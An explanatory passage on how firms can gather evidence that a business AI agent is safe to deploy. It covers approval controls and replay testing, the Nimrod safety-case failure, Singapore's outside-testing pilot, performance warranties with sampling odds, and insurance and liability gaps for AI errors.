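Firms often justify a system by comparing it with an existing one that nobody ever certified. If a shop's staff make serious mistakes on 2% of claims, an agent that makes them on 1% looks like an improvement. But the comparison is valid only if both are scored on the same claims by the same rules. There is also a risk that one wrong instruction in the agent's prompt can affect thousands of customers before anyone notices.

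Evidence about an agent should also show that its limits work. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), an evaluation framework for business agents, distinguishes records of what happened from proof that a control would have stopped a forbidden action. If a finance agent prepares a $75,000 payment, for example, the system should hold it until someone with sufficient authority approves it. Sure proposes a receipt for each decision, recording the attempted action, the authority behind it, the rule applied and the outcome. A tester can then replay the request without the approval to check that the system holds the payment. A year of logs with no unapproved payments would be weaker evidence, because the agent may never have attempted one.

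A complete assurance case can still be wrong. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the loss of a British military aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, which killed all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but the people who wrote it missed serious fire hazards. Haddon-Cave found that many of those involved had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe and had treated the case as paperwork. The shop should therefore ask someone who didn't build the agent to look for reasons the case might fail.

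### Outside testers in Singapore

Few deployers have such a person on staff. In February 2025 Singapore's AI Verify Foundation and the country's media and technology regulator began a pilot that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The testers examined real applications, not just the models inside them.

The pilot's report, published that May, drew four main lessons. Deciding what to test took a lot of effort, because the important risks depended on how each organisation used its system. Suitable test data rarely existed beforehand. Testing only the final output was often not enough, and testers learned more by also checking intermediate steps, such as which documents the software retrieved. Language models were useful as judges, but only with careful design and human checks.

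The lesson about intermediate steps fits the earlier interviews, in which teams often couldn't tell which part of a product had failed. But the pilot was designed to develop testing practice and had no comparison group, so it can't show that applications with an outside tester later failed less often.

### Warranties and insurance

A developer can back its test results with a *performance warranty*, a promise to compensate the customer if the system falls below a stated level of performance. Munich Re, a German reinsurance company, has insured such promises since 2018. Its specialists first examine how the developer built and tested the model so they can estimate how often it will miss the agreed level. The payment may be a refund of fees or cover part of the customer's loss, depending on the contract.

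The contract has to specify how to measure performance. Suppose a supplier promises the shop that its agent will make serious mistakes on no more than 1% of claims. The two parties check 400 random claims each month, and the supplier pays if they find more than four serious mistakes. An agent with a true rate of 0.8% is within the limit, but the supplier would still pay in 22% of months because of chance variation in the sample. At a true rate of 2%, the supplier would pay in 90% of months. A larger sample would reduce both the risk of paying when the agent is within the limit and the risk of not paying when it isn't, but would take more staff time to check. The parties also need to agree who pays if the shop changes the prompt or starts selling furniture.

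Other insurers cover losses from a fall in performance after an initial test. In April 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering such cover through underwriters at Lloyd's of London. It assesses a model before issuing a policy, and the policy can cover losses that arise because the model later performs worse than it did in the assessment. Like an acceptance test, the assessment is less reliable if its test cases don't represent the model's later work.

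*Liability insurance* covers claims that other people make against the policyholder. If the agent discloses a customer's address and she sues, the policy may cover the shop. If the agent pays a $200 refund to someone who isn't entitled to it, the shop has lost its own money, which an ordinary liability policy doesn't cover.

Even claims by other people may now fall outside the shop's policy. American Banker's first essay reports that Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, issued clauses that let insurers exclude generative AI from commercial general liability policies from 1 January 2026. Insurers can choose whether to use the clauses, so a firm's cover depends on the wording of its own policy. The essay also cites a finding that American lawsuits about generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. It doesn't give the number of cases, and there were very few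 such systems in 2021, so the percentage is a poor guide to a firm's chance of a claim.

The supplier's contract may not cover the gap. According to American Banker, suppliers limit their liability to 12 months of fees. If the shop pays $2,000 a month for its model, it could recover at most $24,000 from the supplier, less than a quarter of what the agent can pay out in one day. The shop could ask for a higher limit, but lowering the agent's daily payout cap would be quicker and wouldn't depend on winning a dispute.

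Insurers could eventually provide better evidence than regulators can about which tests are worth requiring. They see a system's test results before they issue a policy and its losses afterwards. If they published both for enough similar systems, including some they insured without detailed testing, others could check whether good results predicted lower losses. Those checks would need to account for careful firms being more likely to volunteer for tests.
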